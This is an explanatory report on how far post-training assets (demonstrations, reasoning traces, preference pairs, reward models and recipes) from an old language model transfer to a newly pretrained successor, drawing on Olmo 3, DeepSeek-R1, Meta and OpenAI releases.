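# Reusing Post-Training Data and Methods on Successor Base Models

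## What post-training adds to a base model, and what a successor could inherit

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers build one in two broad phases. In pretraining, they train a neural network on trillions of words, mostly from the web, until it is good at predicting how a passage continues. The result is a base model. In post-training, they use example answers, judgements of quality and practice on tasks to turn the base model into something that follows instructions, reasons at length and operates software. Every so often they replace the base model with a newly pretrained one, and they have to decide what to do with the post-training work from the old one.

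If the gains from post-training carry over to a new base model, they accumulate across generations; otherwise, developers must pay to produce them again each time. This also bears on whether AI systems that improve AI software could accelerate AI progress without more hardware, a scenario known as a software intelligence explosion.

### From text predictor to agent

Outsiders can only guess how most commercial models were made, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the data, code, intermediate versions and training logs for Olmo 3 along with the finished models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The models come in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts.

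Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from web pages, academic PDFs and similar sources. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. A base model trained this way holds a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably respond to a question with an answer. Given an exam question, for example, it may well continue with more exam questions.

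Mid-training came next and used 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the pretraining total. The team chose this data to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces, which are written records of the steps taken to solve a problem. A short stage on long documents then extended the model's maximum input to about 65,000 tokens.

Post-training proper followed in three steps. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), works like pretraining, except that the model learns to reproduce good responses to prompts. For Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons before it answers, those responses included long reasoning traces. The second step was preference training, in which each example holds two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. The Olmo team used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of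 the preferred response relative to the other. Other developers first train a separate reward model on such pairs and use it to score new responses. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without long reasoning, learned from about 260,000 pairs, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

Reinforcement learning (RL) came last. The model attempted problems from a set of about 105,000 prompts, a grader scored the attempts, and training made high-scoring kinds of response more likely. A grader can be a check of a numerical answer, a suite of software tests or another model. The grader, the task and any tools together make up an RL environment. Unlike in SFT, where the model is shown someone else's answers, in RL it learns from its own attempts, so what it can learn depends on what it can already sometimes do.

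Even after all this, the model only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, or harness, which is software that supplies the prompt, detects when the output is a request to use a tool, runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. Olmo 3 Instruct was trained to make such requests with data created for function calling. Greg Brockman told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that "it's no longer just about the model. It's about the harness." Users often cannot tell the two apart. Anthropic found three bugs that had affected its coding agent, Claude Code, during March and April 2026, and *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) describes engineers who had blamed the model.

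### How much of the finished model comes from post-training

Post-training adds a lot to a base model, on the available evidence, though the cleanest figures come from small models. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* reports that Ai2 raised the average score of OLMoE Instruct from 35 to 48 between its first and second versions while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged. Interconnects counts mid-training as part of post-training, so this gain may reflect more than SFT, preference training and RL. The same article quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying that most of the improvement in Claude 3.6 and 3.7 came from post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* illustrates the possible savings with a hypothetical developer who spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on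 post-training. Using the reasoning methods that arrived around September 2024, that developer could match the result with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

What post-training adds to a base model is disputed. Interconnects argues that it mostly draws out and amplifies behaviour already present in the base model, much as a Formula 1 team spends a season improving the aerodynamics around a fixed chassis and engine. Its best evidence is that RL on a few thousand mathematics problems can beat supervised training on millions of worked examples. The opposing view is that post-training teaches skills. Evidence for this view includes OpenMathInstruct 2, a dataset with which performance kept improving up to 14.3 million examples. Interconnects replies that most of that gain came early, but concedes that post-training can teach new skills and that it is hard to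 know when a skill is really new.

The dispute matters to anyone about to replace a base model. If post-training mainly elicits abilities the base model already has, a better base model will have them too, and a modest amount of old data may be enough to elicit them again. If it mainly teaches new skills, those skills are contained in the post-training data and the weights it changed, and a developer who cannot carry those over loses the skills. Post-training probably does both, in proportions that may differ between, say, a polite tone and the use of an accounting package.

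### What is left when the old model goes

If Ai2 replaced Olmo 3, it would still have the prompts, example responses, reasoning traces and preference pairs, along with the graders and the environments around them. It would also have the post-trained weights, and could compute how far they had moved from the base model's. It would still have the training procedure: the code, the order of the stages, the data mixture and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Anyone who had built an agent on Olmo 3 would still have the scaffold.

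Some of these are tied to the old model much more closely than others. A mathematics problem with a known answer doesn't depend on any model. A preference pair reflects the strengths and mistakes of the models that wrote the two responses, and a new model may make different mistakes. Weight changes are the most closely tied, because they adjust particular numbers in the old model, and a new pretraining run will produce different numbers.

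A successor can also inherit from its predecessor before its own post-training begins. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that developers save records of a model's attempts in RL environments and use them in the mid-training of later models. A later base model may therefore already have learned much of what its predecessor learned in post-training.

### Four kinds of succession

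How much can carry over depends on what replaces what, and "new model" covers at least four different things.

- **More post-training on the same base.** Olmo 3.1 Think 32B is an example: the team ran the RL stage for longer and got a better model. Nothing underneath changed, so every asset still fits.
- **Further pretraining of the same base.** The developer takes the existing base model and trains it on more text, often to add recent knowledge or prepare it for RL. The weights move, but from a shared starting point.
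- **A new pretraining run with the same architecture.** The design of the network stays the same, perhaps at a different size, but training starts from scratch.
- **A new architecture or model family.** DeepSeek's V4, for instance, introduced new attention mechanisms, the parts of the network that relate one token to others, in order to handle much longer inputs than V3.

A post-training recipe can work less well on a successor with a different architecture. Ai2 (2026) built Olmo Hybrid, which replaces part of the usual transformer design with recurrent layers. In pretraining, it matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens. After post-training with the Olmo 3 recipe, however, it did better than Olmo 3 on knowledge but worse on extended reasoning. Ai2's earlier recipes had worked largely unchanged, according to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future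 LLM architectures*.

### The GPT-5 sequence

OpenAI's releases mix several of these kinds, and the company discloses little about which is which. Kourabi and Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o's base model, and that 18 months of gains therefore came from post-training and RL alone. In August 2026, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 noted in *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光* that OpenAI had never confirmed that these models share a base.

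OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) presented GPT-5.1 as the next model in the GPT-5 series when it reached developers in November 2025. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 followed, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implies that versions 5.1 to 5.4 were updates on an existing base, since GPT-4.5 dates from early 2025. The closest OpenAI has come to confirming this was before the release, when Brockman told Kantrowitz that he thought of a coming model codenamed Spud as "a new base, as a new pretrain", with perhaps two years of research behind it. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) identifies Spud as GPT-5.5.

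GPT-5.1 to 5.4 most likely form one line of descent with at least one round of further pretraining, between 5.1 and 5.2, rather than one untouched base with ever more RL on top. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1* page for developers lists a knowledge cutoff, the date at which the model's training data ends, of 30 September 2024, while its *GPT-5.2* page lists 31 August 2025. Practice on tasks is unlikely to have added eleven months of general knowledge, and Kourabi and Patel attribute OpenAI's refreshed cutoffs to continued mid-training. GPT-5.4 has the same August 2025 cutoff as GPT-5.2, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking challenge Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*. The history may be more complicated, though. Kan and colleagues call Spud OpenAI's first new scale-up in pretraining since GPT-4.5, but add that "garlic doesn't count", which suggests some other pretraining effort in between.

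It is also not public whether GPT-5.5 kept its predecessors' architecture. OpenAI began a phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). SemiAnalysis had told clients in July that a much larger pretraining run, codenamed Doug, was under way.

### Measuring what carries over

Scores from successive releases cannot show how much a new model inherited, because the base model and the post-training can both change between releases. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, up from 75.1% for GPT-5.4, but only 58.6% on the software test SWE-Bench Pro, up from 57.7%. The base model had changed between the two releases, and the post-training very probably had too. On the 2025 questions of AIME, a mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter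 Olmo model went from 0.9% in the Olmo 2 generation to 78.1% in Olmo 3.1 Think, but its base and post-training had both changed as well.

A fair test holds the new base fixed and varies only the asset. It needs three scores on the same benchmark: the new base alone, the new base with the old asset, and the new base with an asset made afresh for it. From these comes the yardstick for the sections that follow:

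*share of the gain recovered = (new base with the old asset − new base alone) / (new base with a fresh asset − new base alone)*

In a hypothetical example, the new base model scores 40 alone, 58 with the old preference data, and 64 with newly collected preference data. The old data therefore recovers 18 of the 24 points that the new data adds, or 75%. A share of 100% means remaking the asset would have gained nothing, zero means the old asset didn't help, and a negative share means it lowered the score.

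The ratio is biased because researchers rarely remake an old asset in exactly the old way. They use a stronger model to write the responses, a better filter, or more data. If an improved recipe raised the fresh score in the example from 64 to 70, the share recovered would drop to 60%, even though the old data transferred just as well. Many published comparisons therefore understate how reusable the old asset is.

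"New base alone" is an unreliable baseline when mid-training already includes instructions and old reasoning traces, because part of the inheritance then counts as belonging to the base. A high share also doesn't imply a large gain. If a new base can already do nearly everything an old dataset was meant to teach, old and fresh data may each add only one point, making the share 100% even though the old data adds little.

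### Paying once and paying again

Even a fully reusable asset can be expensive to reuse. A developer pays the creation cost once, to make the asset, and the rerun cost each time it applies the asset to a new base model.

Post-training data and environments can be very expensive to create. Kan and colleagues report that Google had a nine-figure budget in 2025 just for difficult science and mathematics questions in the style of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. Replicas of websites, on which agents practise clicking and typing, often cost about $20,000 each, and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of them. A developer buys each replica once and uses it again for later models.

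Olmo 3 gives an unusually clear picture of the time and money needed to rerun post-training on a new base. Training the 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million. About 47 of those days went to pretraining, mid-training and the long-document stage, and about nine to post-training. These figures mostly exclude research, because the team had already worked out the recipe. Applying existing data and methods to a new base of that size would therefore take roughly nine days, or about $440,000 at the same price if the whole cluster was in use. The nine days include running each stage several times to find good settings.

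The cost of rerunning RL on a new model depends heavily on the environment, because the model has to make its own attempts and something has to grade them. Kourabi and Patel describe the cost of making and grading 64 attempts at a coding task as trivial. But a single biological experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours, and a developer that uses such experiments for grading has to spend that money and time again for every model it trains.

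## Demonstrations and reasoning traces

Example responses are the easiest part of an old model's post-training to move to a new one, because they are only text, which any language model can train on. The new model may split words into different tokens and use different markers around a prompt, but software handles both changes. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) trained three families of coding model on the same 100,000 examples and had to adapt only the template around each example.

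The training objective is equally indifferent to where the text came from. Given a set D of prompts x with example responses y, SFT adjusts the model's weights θ to minimise

*L(θ) = −(1/|D|) Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₖ log π_θ(yₖ | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)*

Here π_θ is the probability the model gives to the k-th token of the response, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The formula is the same whether a person, the old model or a rival's model wrote y. A token with a probability of 99% adds only 0.01 to the loss, while a token at 1% adds 4.6. The gradient on each correct token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so training acts mostly on tokens to which the model gave low probability.

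### How old demonstrations lose value

A new base model may already have the skill that the old responses teach. It then already expects most of their tokens, so training on them changes little. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), on training models for physical tasks, describes the contribution of already-learned examples as negligible. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) put two Qwen models through the same later stages of training, SFT on the model's own correct answers followed by preference training. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 31.0% to 42.8% on chemistry questions, but the 27-billion-parameter model only from 79.0% to 79.6%. A model that starts at 79% has less to gain from such training, although this experiment did not test old data, since each model learned from its own samples.

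Old traces can also be worse than those the new model could write. As *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) explains, SFT fits a single reference answer without accounting for the model's own distribution over answers. If the successor would have found a shorter or more reliable solution, SFT shifts probability from that solution to the old one.

Reasoning traces help most when they come from a model stronger than the student. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after SFT on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The trained version solved more problems even when both had many attempts at each, so the traces probably added ways of reasoning that the student could not have found by sampling.

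*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on the same roughly 1,000 questions (s1K), with reasoning traces generated by different models. Replacing the original Gemini traces with DeepSeek-R1 traces raised the score on the 2025 AIME from 26.7% to 60.0% and on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 59.6% to 63.6%. The 2024 AIME score did not change. Traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave lower scores than the Gemini traces on both GPQA Diamond and the 2024 AIME. AIME scores are noisy because each year's competition has only 30 questions. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), scores from repeated runs of one unchanged model ranged from 60% to 80% on the 2024 questions and from 43% to 70% on the 2025 ones. Of the AIME differences in *OpenThoughts* described here, only the gain on the 2025 questions is larger than this variation.

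The OpenThoughts project also gives a rough idea of how quickly a collection of traces can become outdated. It trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on successive versions of its dataset, all released in 2025. On GPQA Diamond, the model scored about 24% before this training, 44.1% with the first version and 53.7% with the third, so the first version produced about two-thirds of the third's gain. On the 2024 AIME, the scores were 15.0%, 29.3% and 69.0%, and the share was only about a quarter. The third version had ten times as many examples, so these shares understate the quality of the older traces. The results still suggest that old data falls further behind on hard problems.

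Third, a trace can lose value because its style suits some models and not others. Tests that hold the data fixed and change the model show this best.

### The same data on different models

Erfanian and colleagues studied code completion, in which a model fills a gap using the code before and after it. Their 100,000 training targets were lines that developers had written in public repositories, so the targets didn't reflect any model's style. They measured how often each model reproduced the developer's line exactly on 1,950 test items. Guha and colleagues ran a similar test with 100,000 reasoning traces on two general-purpose models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family.

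| Data and test | Model | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion, exact match (Erfanian and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.9 | 61.7 | 18.8 |
| | StarCoder2-7B | 43.9 | 59.3 | 15.4 |
| | CodeLlama-7B | 23.6 | 58.7 | 35.1 |
| Reasoning traces, MATH500 (Guha and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6 | 89.0 | 18.4 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2 | 83.8 | 40.6 |
| Reasoning traces, AIME 2024 (Guha and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0 | 54.3 | 39.3 |
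| | Llama-3.1-8B | 4.7 | 37.0 | 32.3 |

Every model gained a lot, but much of CodeLlama's 35-point gain came from learning when to stop. Before training, it often wrote the right line and then kept going, which counts as a failure. When Erfanian and colleagues cut every output to the length of the correct answer, the three models started between 46% and 49% and gained 11 to 13 points each, so the examples taught all three about the same amount of content.

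The same examples also had a flaw that hurt all three families. Nearly all the targets were short, and on a separate test of filling in whole blocks of code, with outputs cut to length, each model did worse after training than before. CodeLlama fell from 28.8% to 19.4%.

DeepSeek ran the largest of these tests. It took about 800,000 examples it had made for its R1 model and used them for SFT on six Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that models of similar size scored similarly, even across families. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 55.5% on the 2024 AIME and 49.1% on GPQA Diamond, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 50.4% and 49.0%. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of RL instead of SFT. That model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 72.6% for the same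 base trained on the examples. DeepSeek could reuse the examples unchanged on every base but had to adjust the training settings, using an initial learning rate five times higher for the smallest model than for the largest.

The number of old traces a new model needs depends on how capable it already is. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports scores for five sizes of Qwen2.5 model trained on s1K, a set of about 1,000 traces. On the MATH benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 87.0%, close to the 91.4% of DeepSeek's version, which was trained on 800,000 examples. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 42.6%, against 81.8% for DeepSeek's version, which started from a base specialised in mathematics. On the harder AIME questions, even the 32-billion-parameter model needed the larger dataset, scoring 36.7% with s1K and 83.3% with DeepSeek's examples. These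 results fit the view that a little data can elicit what a strong base model already knows, while harder skills take much more.

An average score can hide what a model loses when it learns from old traces. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) compares models question by question, counting both the answers that went from right to wrong and those that went from wrong to right. Base models trained to reason gained a great deal in mathematics and logic. They forgot little in most areas, but much more about culture. The study pools SFT with RL, so training on traces may not have caused all of these changes.

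None of these experiments included a fresh dataset for each model, so they can't measure how much of the gain from fresh data the reused demonstrations recover. They are still strong evidence that demonstrations can work on models other than the one they were written for.

### Traces that suit some models better than others

A correct trace can still be poor training data. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten Qwen and Llama models on two sets of solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the first set, which contained long solutions with second thoughts and checks. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which does not reason at length, wrote the second set of shorter solutions. The researchers scored each trained model by its average over five mathematics benchmarks.

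All five models with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with the short solutions, and all five larger ones did better with the long ones. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 34.2 with short solutions and 27.0 with long ones, while the 32-billion-parameter model scored 59.3 with short and 73.0 with long. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 45.9 with a mix of one long solution for every four short ones, which was better than with either set alone. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites later work in which small student models got much worse after even a little training on long traces.

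A successor is usually stronger than the model it replaces, so the opposite lesson from this experiment applies to most developers. A new 32-billion-parameter model trained on short worked solutions, the kind common before reasoning models arrived, would have scored almost 14 points lower than one trained on the newer kind of trace. The old solutions would have been correct and would have loaded without trouble, but they would have taught the model to stop thinking too early.

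Part of the mismatch may come from wording. Li and colleagues found that the tokens whose rank in the student's predictions changed most during training were mostly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". The SFT loss counts an unfamiliar phrase as much as an unfamiliar step in a proof. A student with limited capacity may learn the style of long reasoning without learning the reasoning itself. Lack of knowledge seems to matter too, because small models specialised in mathematics did better with long traces than general models of the same size.

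A stronger model can be a worse teacher. Guha and colleagues had three reasoning models answer the same questions, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model separately on 31,600 answers from each. DeepSeek-R1 beats QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 points on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance exam questions. Yet when the training questions were in mathematics, the student averaged 44.2 across eight benchmarks with QwQ's answers and 41.6 with R1's. QwQ's answers also produced the better student when the training questions were about code. With answers from the third model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the student averaged about 30.

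QwQ may have been the better teacher because it and the student both descend from Qwen2.5 models, but the experiment did not test this. If this explanation is right, traces from a developer's own previous model may suit its successor better than traces from a stronger outside model. Choosing a teacher requires a small trial on the new base model, because a model with higher benchmark scores can be a worse teacher.

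### Keeping the problems and regenerating the answers

Developers commonly keep the prompts and known answers and have the newest available model write new responses, which replaces only the part of the dataset that becomes outdated. Guha and colleagues did this for every question they collected, even where an answer already existed.

A freshly pretrained base model cannot yet write good responses, so an older model has to supply the first ones. For R1, DeepSeek took thousands of prompts, sampled traces from R1-Zero, an earlier experimental model, and kept those that were readable and had correct final answers. DeepSeek then used its existing model, DeepSeek-V3, to clean up the traces, which became a starter set for SFT. A first round of RL then produced an intermediate model good enough to write the main dataset.

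*DeepSeek-R1* explains what went into that dataset. For mathematics, code, science and logic, the team kept its prompts and had the intermediate model answer each one several times. It threw out wrong answers and traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 examples. For writing, factual questions and translation, where correctness is harder to check, it reused portions of the SFT data from DeepSeek-V3. Those portions and some new software-engineering examples added about 200,000 more. For some of these tasks, the team had V3 write a chain of reasoning before the answer.

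DeepSeek then trained the original base model on this text, without using the intermediate model's weights. The resulting model scored 78.1% on the 2024 AIME, against 74.0% for the intermediate model, and 64.6% against 63.5% on the coding test LiveCodeBench. Training on the text was enough to transfer the gains from a round of RL to a copy of the base model that had not gone through it. The conditions were ideal because the model that generated the text and the model trained on it shared a base. A successor with a different base might recover less of the gains.

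Regeneration was also cheap. DeepSeek puts the cost of creating its SFT data at 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000, out of $294,000 for R1-Zero and R1 together. That covers computing but not the human work of collecting prompts and checking some of the outputs. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which successful attempts from preliminary RL runs go back into the SFT data.

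Checking the new answers does not appear to help much, at least for small models. In Guha and colleagues' main experiments, no method of filtering answers clearly beat keeping them all. On an earlier version of their data, checking raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average from 62.1 to 64.5 but lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's from 45.0 to 41.9. They also found that sampling 16 answers to each question worked about as well as collecting more questions, so a modest set of old problems can yield a lot of useful training data.

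Other developers have each model write its own training data. In *ActICL* (2026), several models share a list of tasks, but each learns only from its own fully successful attempts, so the examples stay within its ability. The drawback is that a model can't produce examples for problems it can't solve. For *LightReasoner* (2025), each model made one attempt at every question in a school mathematics set, and the number of usable solutions ranged from 4,000 to 7,000 depending on the model, leaving out the problems from which a weak model had most to learn.

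*ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* describes a way to use old answers on such problems. The model drafts an answer, edits it with the old answer in view, and trains on the edited version if it passes a check. The edited version gains the idea the draft was missing but stays close to the model's own wording.

### Is a fixed dataset a handicap?

Regeneration would matter more if models learned much better from their own samples than from a fixed set of another model's. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar tested this in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (September 2026). Their main experiments used Llama teachers with 8 billion parameters and Llama students with 1 billion, on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. Some students trained on fixed responses from the teacher (off-policy data), and others on responses they generated during training (on-policy data). The researchers varied the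 learning rate and the training objective separately, because earlier comparisons had tended to change everything at once.

With the best settings for each, students averaged 73% accuracy when trained on fixed data and 72% when trained on their own samples. Forgetting depended on the learning rate rather than the type of data. With either type, scores on unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher rate. When an old dataset seems to have damaged a new model, the actual cause may be the wrong learning rate.

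Students that trained on their own samples did better on harder versions of the arithmetic task, though the advantage did not reliably last through a later round of RL. The setup favored fixed data in one respect, because students in both groups learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than plain text. It also used current teachers that were much stronger than their students. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that data becomes less useful just because it is fixed, but it provides little evidence about traces from models that the student has surpassed.

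### One problem from an old dataset

*DeepSeek-R1* includes a representative math problem from its SFT data. Positive numbers a₁ to aₙ add up to 17, and Sₙ is the smallest possible value of the sum of √((2k − 1)² + aₖ²) for k from 1 to n. The task is to find the only n for which Sₙ is a whole number, which is 12.

The trace begins by treating each term as the sloping side of a right-angled triangle. Placed end to end, these sides form a path that climbs 1, then 3, then 5, and so on, for a total climb of n² and a total sideways distance of 17. The shortest such path is a straight line of length √(17² + n⁴), which a solver could take as Sₙ at once. The trace mentions the straight line but expresses doubt that it applies, then uses calculus to reach the same formula many lines later. For Sₙ to be a whole number m, m² must equal n⁴ + 289, so (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289. The only factors that work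 are 1 and 289, which give m = 145 and n² = 144. The trace ends by checking n = 12 in the formula.

A developer with a stronger successor can still use the problem and its answer. The trace is correct, and the check at the end is a good habit to teach, but training on the whole trace would also make the successor more likely to abandon a sound geometric argument halfway through.

The developer can decide whether to reuse an old trace by giving the successor some initial training and letting it try the problem, say, 16 times. If it solves the problem every time, the successor has little left to learn from it, and the developer can drop it, keeping a few easy problems for balance. If it succeeds six times, the developer can train on one or two of those six solutions and retire the old trace. *EmbodiedMind* sorts its examples in much this way and leaves out those the model never gets right.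 But the old trace may be the only worked solution the developer has for such a problem, and the successor can train on it directly or use it to correct a draft.

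## Preference data and reward models

Preference pairs are useful for teaching qualities that people recognise more easily than they produce, such as tact or clarity. But because of how developers train on the pairs, they depend more than demonstrations do on the models that wrote the responses.

### From comparisons to training

Most preference training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the gap between two scores determines how likely one response is to win:

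*P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))*

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring one 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%.

A reward model is a language model that outputs r. To make one, Meta started from a chat model and replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that produces a single number, as *Llama 2* (2023) describes. Training then minimises the following loss over pairs with a preferred response y_c and a rejected response y_r:

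*L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))*

Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead uses the change in the model's own probabilities as the score, r(x, y) = β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training and β is a constant. Substituting this into the loss above gives

*L = −log σ(β log(π_θ(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)))*

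Ai2's open post-training recipe for Llama models, *Tulu 3* (2024), also divides each logarithm by the length of the response to counter a bias towards long answers.

The DPO loss shows how an old preference pair can lose its value. The loss depends only on the ratio of each response's probability under π_θ to its probability under π_ref. These are identical at the start of training, so every pair has the same loss, log 2, even if the model would never write either response. Halving the probability of a bad response then lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model used to give that response 20% of the time or once in a billion attempts, though users will notice only the first change. A new model can therefore fit a dataset of its predecessor's mistakes without correcting its own, unless it generalises from those mistakes to its own.

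Reinforcement learning (RL) with a reward model avoids part of this problem. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) explains that DPO trains on fixed pairs, while in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RL algorithm, the reward model scores what the model writes during training. The reward model then has to be accurate on text that may look quite different from anything in its own training data.

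### How quickly reward models go stale

When Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023, its annotators wrote prompts and picked the better of two responses from different variants of the model. Meta collected these comparisons in weekly batches, eventually more than a million, and used them to train better reward models and then better chat models. Each improvement to the chat model changed its responses, and *Llama 2* reports that a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on kinds of response it has not seen. Meta therefore gathered fresh preferences on the latest chat model's responses before each new round of training.

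*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) later measured the drop in work on Meta's chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In late 2024, the Meta team retrained its reward model each time a new batch of comparisons arrived. The table shows how often each version picked the response that annotators preferred. Guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model's training data (2024) | September batch (%) | October batch (%) | November batch (%) | December batch (%) |
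|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| Up to October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| Up to November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| Up to December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September reward model's accuracy dropped 15 points on a batch collected less than a month later. On a harder set of comparisons, which annotators made while chatting with the model, its accuracy fell to between 50% and 51%, no better than chance. The chat models were all built on Llama 3.1, so a reward model can become less accurate even when the base model stays the same. The users and their conversations also changed between batches, which probably explains some of the drop.

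The old comparisons remained more useful than the old reward model. The December version, trained on all four batches, did as well on the September pairs as the September version had. Nie and colleagues credit their annotation guidelines, which they kept consistent so that labels from different months would not contradict each other. The table doesn't measure how much the September pairs helped with the December ones, but they clearly did no harm. Meta had also found that older public comparisons did no harm, and kept them in the mix for Llama 2.

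According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used all the accumulated preference comparisons to train the reward model in each of six rounds of post-training, but used only the latest batches for DPO. This makes sense because a reward model has to score a wide range of text, so old examples add coverage. DPO trains the language model directly on preference pairs, which help most when they resemble the model's current outputs.

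A reward model can also become unreliable for a chat model within a single round. The reward model for one version of Meta's character chatbot scored the new version's responses higher in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, an unusually high figure. But in a live test, a measure of how much active users engaged with the chatbot fell by 2.9%. The team now treats any win rate above 65% as a warning.

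### Reward models built on a different model

A reward model can also fail because it started from the wrong model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used 17 reward models separately to train the same chat model, Tülu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. The chat model averaged 54.1 across nine benchmarks before this training. The competent reward models that had started from Tülu models and learned from Tülu's preference pairs raised its average to between 59.5 and 60.7. Three that had started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct raised it only to between 54.5 and 56.4, less than half the gain, even though they had learned from the same preference data and scored higher on the paper's benchmark for reward models.

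Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a pretrained base and differ only in their post-training. A predecessor with a different base would be less similar to its successor, so its reward model might do even worse, but the study did not test this. The study also excluded reward models with a different tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) because they are complicated to use in PPO. It tested only three mismatched reward models and one chat model, so the size of the performance drop is uncertain.

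The mismatched reward models worked well for selecting among finished responses. Malik and colleagues had the same chat model write 16 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. The Llama-based reward models averaged 54.7 to 56.4, and none of the Tülu-based ones averaged above 53.8. An old reward model may therefore remain useful for filtering a successor's training data even if it works poorly for RL. A likely reason is that RL keeps pushing the model towards whatever scores well, including responses the reward model overrates, while selection can only pick from what the model already writes.

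Malik and colleagues advise developers to reuse the recipe for a good reward model rather than the reward model itself. Rerunning the recipe costs little. One pass over the data took 64 GPU-hours for a reward model with 8 billion parameters, and training one with 70 billion took 1,280. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate used to calculate the Olmo 3 costs, those runs would cost about $130 and $2,600.

### Old pairs on new models

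Preference pairs tend to work best when the model being trained wrote at least one of the responses. The Tülu team found that, with the same prompts, their model had a higher average score when every pair included one of its own responses than when other models wrote both. *3D-Properties* (2024) also found that adding responses from outside models made DPO less effective.

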